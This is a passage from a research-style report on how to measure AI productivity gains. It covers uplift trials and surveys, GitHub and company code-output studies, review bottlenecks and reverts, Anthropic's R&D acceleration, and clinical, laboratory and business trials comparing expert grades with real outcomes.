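METR's pilot doesn't answer the training question by itself, because Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 differ by more than a single round of training. A developer would have to compare the versions from just before and just after that round, with the same tools and instructions. The pilot also used only one task, and a program can measure success on it by timing the script. To learn whether expert grades are right, researchers would have to use something like a financial report and measure what happened to it after somebody used it.

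The design can't show whether AI helps at all. If a job takes 20% longer with the old model than by hand, and 10% longer with the new one, the new model will look better even though people would work fastest without either. Selection bias could also return, because developers may refuse to use an old model once they are used to a much better one. Comparing each model only with its immediate successor would help. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparisons of this kind. But people's tasks also change over time, so multiplying the speed-ups from successive trials may not give a meaningful total.

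Keeping the conditions fixed takes some organization. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such randomized trials. The solutions it documents include shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned infrastructure, which should make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model comes out.

### Surveys and the tasks people wouldn't have done

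When no comparison group is available, researchers can fall back on surveys. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

If people always exaggerated by the same factor, the ratio between the first two figures would still be right, and the value of AI-assisted work would have risen by about half in a year. But respondents gave both figures in 2026, so the earlier figure relies on memory. That figure does roughly match what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, although the recorded times in that trial showed the opposite.

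METR lists other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. Two questions that METR meant to be equivalent produced noticeably different answers. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, since they may judge the value of an employee's work more accurately than the employee does.

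METR asked about value because a person can save a lot of time on work that isn't worth much. In its post *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift, its word for the productivity gain from AI. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they would have chosen without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth. Under some simplifying assumptions,

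$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

METR describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer keeps the same schedule, producing eight changes instead of four. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, it rises by 41%.

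The three measures differ more as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a code change that used to take five hours now takes one, the measures become 67%, 200% and 124% (for value). So two people with the same gain in value can honestly report very different speed-ups, depending on which tasks they have in mind.

The gap can be enormous for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report that one of them began building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he hadn't thought the apps worth building before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

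The inequality holds only if people know which tasks AI speeds up and divide their time accordingly. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that they do. Someone who wrongly believes that AI speeds up a task will do more of it, and METR notes that such mistakes could even reverse the inequality.

Estimates based on finished work have the same problem. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have taken to write the code that 41 core contributors added to OpenAI's Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days yielded code estimated at more than 24 hours of work without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. For the median code change, the highest of the three models' estimates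 was 2.5 times the lowest.

Inside an AI company, the only comparison group left may be the company's own staff in earlier years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach, comparing the recent pace of improvement in Anthropic's models with the pace before October 2025. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the change came from AI rather than from other things the company did differently that year.

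## Counting finished output, review time and rework in software firms

A company whose developers all use AI still has records of what they produced. Software firms' records are unusually good because they log every change to the code with its date. These records cover far more people than METR's trials did, and they show what happened to the work after delivery. But measured output can rise without anybody getting more useful software.

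Developers save their changes in bundles called commits and submit one or more commits as a pull request. After reviewers have merged some of these, the team publishes a new version, or release. Each stage has its own count:

| Count | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text that developers added or changed | AI tends to write wordier code |
| Commits | Saved bundles of changes | Some people save hourly, others weekly |
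| Pull requests | Changes proposed for review | A developer can split one fix into three |
| Closed issues | Bugs and requests marked as done | One issue may take an hour and another a month |
| Releases | Published versions | Many teams publish on a fixed schedule, however much has changed |
| Downloads | Installations by users | They depend on search rankings, and some users never open the program |
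| Reverts | Merged changes that developers later undid | They leave out faults that nobody noticed or that somebody patched |

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through all of these stages up to release. They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each tool.

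| | Lines | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |

Press figures differ because journalists quote different parts of this table. Quartz (2026) contrasts 741% more lines with 20% more releases, which is the result for interactive agents alone. The paper's abstract contrasts 180% more commits with 30% more releases, which are the sums across generations (36 + 109 + 34 and 10 + 20). No single group of developers showed a 180% rise, because the autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

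Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 may well have been using it privately.

People may install a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI: a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Activity jumped after people adopted either one, but the subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker's effect settled at 23%. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% effect for interactive agents.

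The small rise in releases is less certain than the large rise in code. It averages very different results. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but barely changed among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex, although the Codex users made 94% more commits.

The release figure also comes from a different group of developers than the commit figure. Demirer and colleagues calculated each developer's percentage change from their own earlier average, so they had to exclude developers who hadn't published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That left about 14,000 of the 121,000 adopters used for the agent commit figure. Developers who publish regularly are probably busier than the rest, and interactive agents raised commits by only 62% among the busiest quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least busy. Part of the drop from 109% to 20% may therefore come from comparing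 different groups. This difference is probably not the main reason, because the drop also appears when Demirer and colleagues estimate the effects separately for developers at different activity levels.

These percentages are also a poor measure of total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%.

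A more basic problem is that releases vary in size. A team that publishes on the first of every month will publish 12 releases a year even if AI doubles the number of features in each. Commits may have grown too. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how coding agents spread on GitHub, found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those made by humans alone. To find out whether output rose, researchers would have to count the features and fixes in each release, and ideally ask users which ones they wanted.

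The study covers only public projects, and some of its data are confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. Demirer and Musolff disclose that they are also paid research consultants for Microsoft. A 20% rise in releases does little to promote the tools, though a 180% rise in commits might.

One of their results comes close to isolating the effect of a better model. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits was fairly stable while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best models available, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. These were the same developers using the same tool with a newer model. They may also have become better at using the tool, but people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it didn't change, showed no such rise. This comparison covers only commits, so it can't show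 whether Opus 4.5 helped anyone ship more software.

### Where the extra code goes

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because each stage needs human effort as well as material from the stage before. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide whether it's ready. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor $G_{s-1}$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, then the next stage's output grows by

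$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\,\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much a stage depends on the material it receives, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$, which makes $\rho = -3$. The low $\sigma$ means extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

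With these values, the formula predicts that a 228% rise in lines leads to a rise of about 54% in files changed, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured rise in releases was 10%. Even with unlimited code, the formula gives only 9.5% more releases, so once code is abundant, an AI system that writes it faster hardly increases releases.

Interactive agents raised releases by about twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. If they are right, the gap between code written and software shipped could narrow as agents take over more of the work.

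The model is only suggestive, since Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five data points and assumed that people don't move their time from writing code to reviewing it, though in practice they would. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises firms to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

New software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at apps in their first three months on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps also stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

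Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly don't reach users. Consistent with this, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings still grew by a third, so some of the new apps did find an audience, even if it was small or drawn from other new apps. The rest may have gone unused because they were worse or because people had no more time to look for new apps. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

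### What happens to review inside companies

Most professional software never appears in a public project or an app store. In October 2026, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton reported on AI use at more than 700 firms. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed issues didn't change significantly. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and reviewers requested changes nearly twice as often.

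These rises are much smaller than the ones on GitHub, perhaps because salaried engineers already write code most days. Someone who makes one commit a month in their spare time can easily double that.

The number of pull requests open at any moment equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. The arrival rate has risen by 23%, so if the 49% is the rise in average time open, the backlog is now $1.23 \times 1.49 \approx 1.83$ times what it was. With 83% more unfinished changes, a developer is more likely to find that a colleague has just altered the same file, which creates further work that no output count includes.

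Merge time includes waiting, so the longer merge time doesn't show that reviewers did more work. A pull request that waits two days for a ten-minute review takes only ten minutes of the reviewer's time. The rise in requests for changes is better evidence of extra work, but it could mean that the code got worse, that reviewers became stricter, or that firms added automated reviewers that comment on everything.

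The flat number of completed issues is also open to interpretation. Managers often plan a fixed number of issues for each month, and engineers who finish early may improve the tests instead of closing another one. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, describe the hope that AI will free engineers for more creative and complex tasks. If that happened, engineers could produce more value while completing the same number of issues.

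Like the GitHub study, this one is observational, so other changes at the firms could affect the results. A fast-growing firm might buy AI tools and hire many inexperienced engineers in the same quarter, and reviews would then take longer whether or not AI helped. An earlier version used data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish's customers may watch these counts more closely than other firms do. Jellyfish summarized that version as showing faster coding with no apparent loss of quality, but little effect so far on business results. The near doubling of requests for changes makes the claim about quality harder to accept without a direct check of the code.

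*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger rise in output at a single medium-sized company, which had committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Among 802 developers, pull requests reached 2.09 times their earlier level, while the share that reviewers merged and the share that developers later reverted stayed flat.

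The company had made the number of merged pull requests a target, and the easiest way to meet such a target is to submit smaller ones, so we can't conclude from this result that output doubled at the same quality. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer conference recommended comparing a team's pull request count with its own past counts, because the count depends on how the team divides up its work and organizes its code. This is generally good advice, but the comparison fails when management gives the team a reason to divide its work differently.

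The study follows one company over time, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the target. Engineers under pressure to double a number might have raised it considerably with the old tools. A better test would give two similar groups of teams the same target and randomly choose which group gets a newer model. Completed issues, weighted by sizes that someone outside the teams estimated in advance, would be a more useful measure than pull requests.

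### Why few reverts don't prove good code

A change counts as a revert only if it has a fault, somebody notices the fault, and the team undoes the change instead of patching it. If $b$ is the share of merged changes with a serious fault, $d$ the chance that someone notices within the period of the study, and $v$ the chance that they then undo the change, the revert rate is

$$r = b \times d \times v$$

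Overloaded reviewers can raise $b$ and lower $d$ at the same time. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes have a serious fault. Reviewers with enough time catch six, which the developers fix before merging. Of the four that get through, someone notices two within three months, and the team reverts one and patches the other.

If the number of pull requests doubles and the reviewers stay the same, they catch only two of the ten faults per 100 changes, so eight get through. They are also too busy to investigate odd behaviour afterwards, so they again notice only two of the faults within three months and revert one. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of merged changes that are faulty has doubled. With twice as many changes, the product has four times as many new faults.

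There is no evidence that this happened at He and colleagues' company. Its reviewers may have coped, perhaps with AI's help, but a flat revert rate is consistent with both possibilities. Even if quality held steady, 2.09 times as many pull requests at the same revert rate means 2.09 times as many reverts, and customers notice the number of failures more than the rate per pull request.

Later rework is a more complete measure because it includes faults that developers patched. A team including Pandita, Devanbu and Izadi (2026) assembled about 110,000 open-source pull requests and found that agent-written code is associated with more churn than human code, meaning developers later rewrote or deleted more of it. This fits maintainers' complaints about the quality of AI-written changes that pass tests.

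Churn, however, includes changes that don't fix defects. Developers may use agents mostly for young projects, where all code changes quickly, or for prototypes they always meant to replace. Agents also make rewriting easy, so a developer may now improve a function that worked but was clumsy, and that churn would be a benefit of AI. Comparing agent and human code of the same age in the same project would remove some of these differences, and reading a sample of the rewrites would show how many corrected mistakes.

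Reverts and churn are weak measures of security, since a flaw in a login page can go unnoticed for years. There seems to be little public data that traces security flaws or service failures to AI-written changes and compares them with those from human-written changes over the same period.

A firm could collect better data itself by drawing a random sample of merged changes each quarter and paying experienced engineers to examine them with no deadline. If the share of changes with serious faults rose from 4% to 8% after a new model arrived, the firm would need about 550 changes from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour each, examining them would take 1,100 hours, which is expensive but probably affordable for a company with 800 developers. The firm should also record which changes cause failures over the next year, because the engineers will miss some faults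 too.

### Anthropic's code and its rate of progress

The same gap between activity and results appears inside Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. He stresses that others at METR disagree, and later rework of agents' code suggests that the assumption about line quality may not hold.

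METR's report of November 2026 measured how quickly Anthropic's models improve, which is a measure further from the code. METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed employees from 12 August to 29 October. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. This is close to METR's overall estimate of about 2 (plausible range 1.3 to 3).

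Anthropic had published its own figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Staff guesses of 12 times are compatible with a doubling if AI speeds up only part of the work. If a share $c$ of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes twice as fast when

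$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{12} = \frac{1}{2}$$

which gives $c \approx 0.55$. So staff could be right about just over half of what they do and still see their models improve only twice as fast.

METR called the guesses very weak evidence, and they had doubled within a few months. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

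METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The change in the index is better established than this explanation, which rests partly on interviews and surveys. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

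The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and METR limits its conclusion to well-defined tasks. Developers can train models on such tasks with rewards that a program computes, so models may be improving faster there than on reports or legal memos. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's summary. To learn whether Anthropic's models are also improving twice as fast at financial reports, researchers would have to give the same reporting tasks to its models from before and after October 2025 and follow what happened to the reports.

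## Measuring effects on patients, customers and businesses

Clinics, call centres and small businesses keep records too, and some of these record how people fared after the work was finished. A few studies set such outcomes beside a judgment of how good the work was. In several of them the judged quality rose while patients did no better, which looks bad for the graders. But a better grade can fail to produce a better outcome for four reasons:

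- People didn't ask for the right help, or they got good advice and didn't follow it.
- Something other than the work held the result back.
- The outcome improved, but the measure was too noisy or the study too small to show it.
- The grade was wrong, and the work was no better than before.

Only the last of these counts against the graders.

### Patients who would have recovered anyway

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) evaluated a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. While the officer types up the visit, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but can then ignore.

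Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. Between January and April 2025, 57 officers with it and 49 without it handled about 39,600 visits. (The paper's abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups' visits add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians, chosen by OpenAI, graded the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Among visits after officers had a month to get used to the tool, the graders found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

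Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Both measures were better in the AI group, but the difference between the two groups of patients could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered.

It's worth asking how large a difference these calls could have shown. The published figures imply that graders saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Since only 4.3% of patients weren't feeling better, most of those errors can't have done anything a patient would notice within eight days. Many were probably omissions such as missing follow-up instructions, which the graders counted under treatment. Suppose, generously, that all of the 4.3% stayed unwell because of a treatment error, and that the errors the tool prevented were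 as harmful as the rest. The expected improvement is then

$$0.127 \times 4.3\% \approx 0.55 \text{ percentage points}$$

The measured improvement was 0.5 points, so the patients' answers are about as favourable as they could have been, unless the tool was especially good at preventing the harmful errors. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever get better under either plan, so a better plan can improve little.

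*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a follow-up trial at Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan.

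The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital, or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

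The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. An estimate whose sign depends on the adjustment is weak evidence. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, since the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. It can't rule out a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate.

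Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, the child would have gone home and might have seemed well two weeks later, so a two-week measure could have missed the benefit. One case can't show how often this happens.

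Patients' behaviour can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who graders thought had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that measured quality by how few patients sought care elsewhere would therefore be rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

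The two Penda studies therefore give little reason to distrust the graders' overall verdict, but they don't do much to prove it right. Readers who see only a summary may not realize how much the favorable findings depend on grades. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts the graded result in its headline, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure.

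### Advice that people don't ask for or don't follow

Good advice has no effect on a patient if the officer ignores it. In the randomized trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

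In the first month of the 2025 study, officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as their colleagues without it would have, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then coached its officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to about 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 13%. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement, but the underlying model was GPT-4o throughout. A firm that coached its staff in the month it switched models could easily attribute an improvement of this size to the new model.

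*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The judged measure was a set of written benchmarks, on which leading models had outscored experts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without supervision. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

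Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference isn't significant, and with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62). The models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers decided to pool all the tasks, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). People with the models also tended to get further before they stopped.

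Several things seem to have gone wrong at once, and the trial can't separate their effects. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that many lacked manual skills that people learn by watching someone else work. The models were also wrong quite often on one of the tasks, so the benchmark scores may have overstated their knowledge.

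Over the eight weeks, people who had the models became less confident in them, while people without them became more confident that the models would have helped. The trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models and more practised users might do considerably better, so the trial is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve today.

Business advice is a clearer example of the same good answer leading to different results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant based on GPT-4, a now outdated model, and measured revenue and profit. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, doesn't establish any effect on the average business. But owners who were already doing well gained just over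 15% from the assistant, while those who were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

Otis and colleagues found that the successful owners asked the AI about similar things to the other group and got similar advice. They attribute the gap to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. A consultant grading the advice would presumably have given both groups' advice about the same marks, and those marks would have been accurate, but predicting the effect on profits would have required knowing who was going to use the advice. Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for a whole trial, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

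### When the graders may be wrong

Most graders in medical studies read the record of a visit and never meet the patient. If a health worker overlooks a symptom, they don't write it down, so the grader sees a treatment plan that fits all the symptoms in the record.

A tool that checks notes also encourages people to write longer ones. By the end of the 2025 Penda study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Graded errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%, and this is where writing more down should most directly improve a grade. Some of that reduction is surely better care, since an officer has to ask a question before noting the answer, but some may be care that officers were already giving without recording it.

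Results from the follow-up trial tentatively point the same way. Graders preferred the AI group's treatment plans, but when Agweyu and colleagues checked specific decisions in the records, they found no clear improvement in antibiotic use, the diagnosis of high blood pressure, or the care of malnourished children. These checks cover a small part of what the clinics do, and the antibiotic check included only 315 patients, so the findings conflict only weakly with the graders' preference.

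AI graders rated the AI group more favorably than physicians did. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same kind of record. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group and o3 found 19% fewer, while physicians found 13% fewer. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already checked the notes and the officers had revised them to pass its check.

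The best evidence that graders can be misled comes from a study in Kano, in northern Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers saw 660 patients at two clinics. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The physicians' ratings cover only 491 patients, because a software error prevented the order of the two versions from being properly randomized for the rest. Academic physicians also graded the plans for 59 patients, working only from the records.

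| Who judged the plans | Plans with any error before AI feedback | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the records of 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) |

Laboratory test results agreed more with the on-site physicians. After the AI feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and each group of added tests found one positive result. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the remaining case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Treatment matched the test results no better than before the feedback. The health workers reported that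 the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, much as the developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time.

The academic physicians may have been wrong, but the study doesn't establish this. Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI suggested extra care. The academic physicians had more training and may have been better at judging the risk of a stroke ten years later. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have known that they wouldn't keep taking the tablets.

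The 59 patients also weren't typical, because the researchers picked cases with serious errors or big changes between versions. Even the 12-point gap between the two groups of physicians would arise by chance about 6% of the time, assuming their ratings are independent. The two groups disagreed more clearly about which version would do less harm. The academic physicians favoured the AI-assisted version by 25 points, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the other version.

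Following the patients for a few years would not show which graders were right, because the on-site physician treated every patient and none received the AI-assisted plan. The study instead compares graders who had only the record with graders who had also met the patient. Those who had met the patient saw almost no improvement.

### Where quality and outcome agree

Results in customer support have been more positive. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages among 5,179 support agents. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) adds that customers' sentiment improved and fewer agents quit, though the most skilled agents gained little. The assistant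 is several generations old, so the 14% figure is out of date.

This comparison is between the amount of work and customers' response to it, so it doesn't directly test expert grades. But agents did get through more work without annoying customers. By contrast, some software firms had more pull requests but no more completed issues.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The lowest-performing fifth of customer-service agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. This may be because the suggestions resemble what a good agent would have written anyway. If so, the same suggestion, with the same grade, would help a weaker agent more than a stronger one. Measuring the difference requires a control group at each skill level, because agents selected for low ratings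 tend to improve even without help.

The effect of quality on outcomes is probably easier to see in customer support than in medicine, because fewer other factors affect the result. The customer reads the suggested text within minutes, and their account then either works or doesn't. A treatment plan's effect depends on an officer's decision, a pharmacy and the patient's habits, and the patient might have recovered without it. So a finding that good grades predict good outcomes in support chats wouldn't tell us much about financial reports, which may go unused for a month before anybody relies on them.

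The randomized trial at Penda also gave some support to the graders' view that treatment plans had improved. After adjustment, average spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient to run. But Agweyu and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact, and the share of feverish patients who got antibiotics didn't clearly change, so officers may just have prescribed cheaper ones.

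### Finding out which link broke

The table sorts the cases by the likeliest explanation. Several have more than one.

| Study | Judged quality | Outcome | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% of patients not better, against 4.3% | Most patients recover anyway; too noisy |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Better-rated diagnoses and plans | Treatment failure in 2.2%, against 2.0% | Too noisy; officers often didn't follow advice |
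| Hong and colleagues | Models ahead of experts on written tests | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% | Too noisy; novices' questions and practical skills |
| Otis and colleagues | Similar advice for strong and weak businesses | About +15% and −8% | Owners' choice and use of the advice |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Fewer errors, according to readers of the records | Treatment no better matched to laboratory tests | Grades possibly wrong |
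| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | More issues resolved per hour | Better customer sentiment | No break |

A firm with a flat outcome can do a rough calculation before it blames anyone. Let $\Delta e$ be the fall in the share of deliverables with a serious error, according to the graders. Let $f$ be the share of the corrected deliverables that somebody actually acts on, and $h$ the share of such errors that would have caused a visible loss. The expected change in the share of deliverables that lead to a loss is then

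$$\Delta Y = \Delta e \times f \times h$$

Suppose a new model cuts the share of financial reports with serious errors by ten percentage points, the director acts on 60% of the reports, and one in five serious errors in those reports would have cost the firm money. The new model would prevent 1.2 losses per 100 reports. A firm that produces 40 reports a year would avoid about one loss every two years, so it could learn little about the graders' accuracy from a year of unchanged results.

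If the expected change is large enough to detect but doesn't appear, the firm should first check whether people used the work, since that is usually easiest to check. Next, as the researchers did in Kano, it should have someone who knows more than the first graders regrade a sample. For financial reports, an accountant with access to the ledgers might grade reports from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one. If the new model's advantage disappears, the first graders were rewarding something other than accuracy. If the advantage remains, the reports probably are better, and the firm should look for the obstacle in what happens to them afterwards.

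## When an outcome measure is the weaker check

Health researchers have long argued about whether to judge hospitals by their patients' outcomes. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, argue against doing so because outcomes correlate poorly with the quality of care. They worry most about outcome figures that funders use to reward or punish hospitals.

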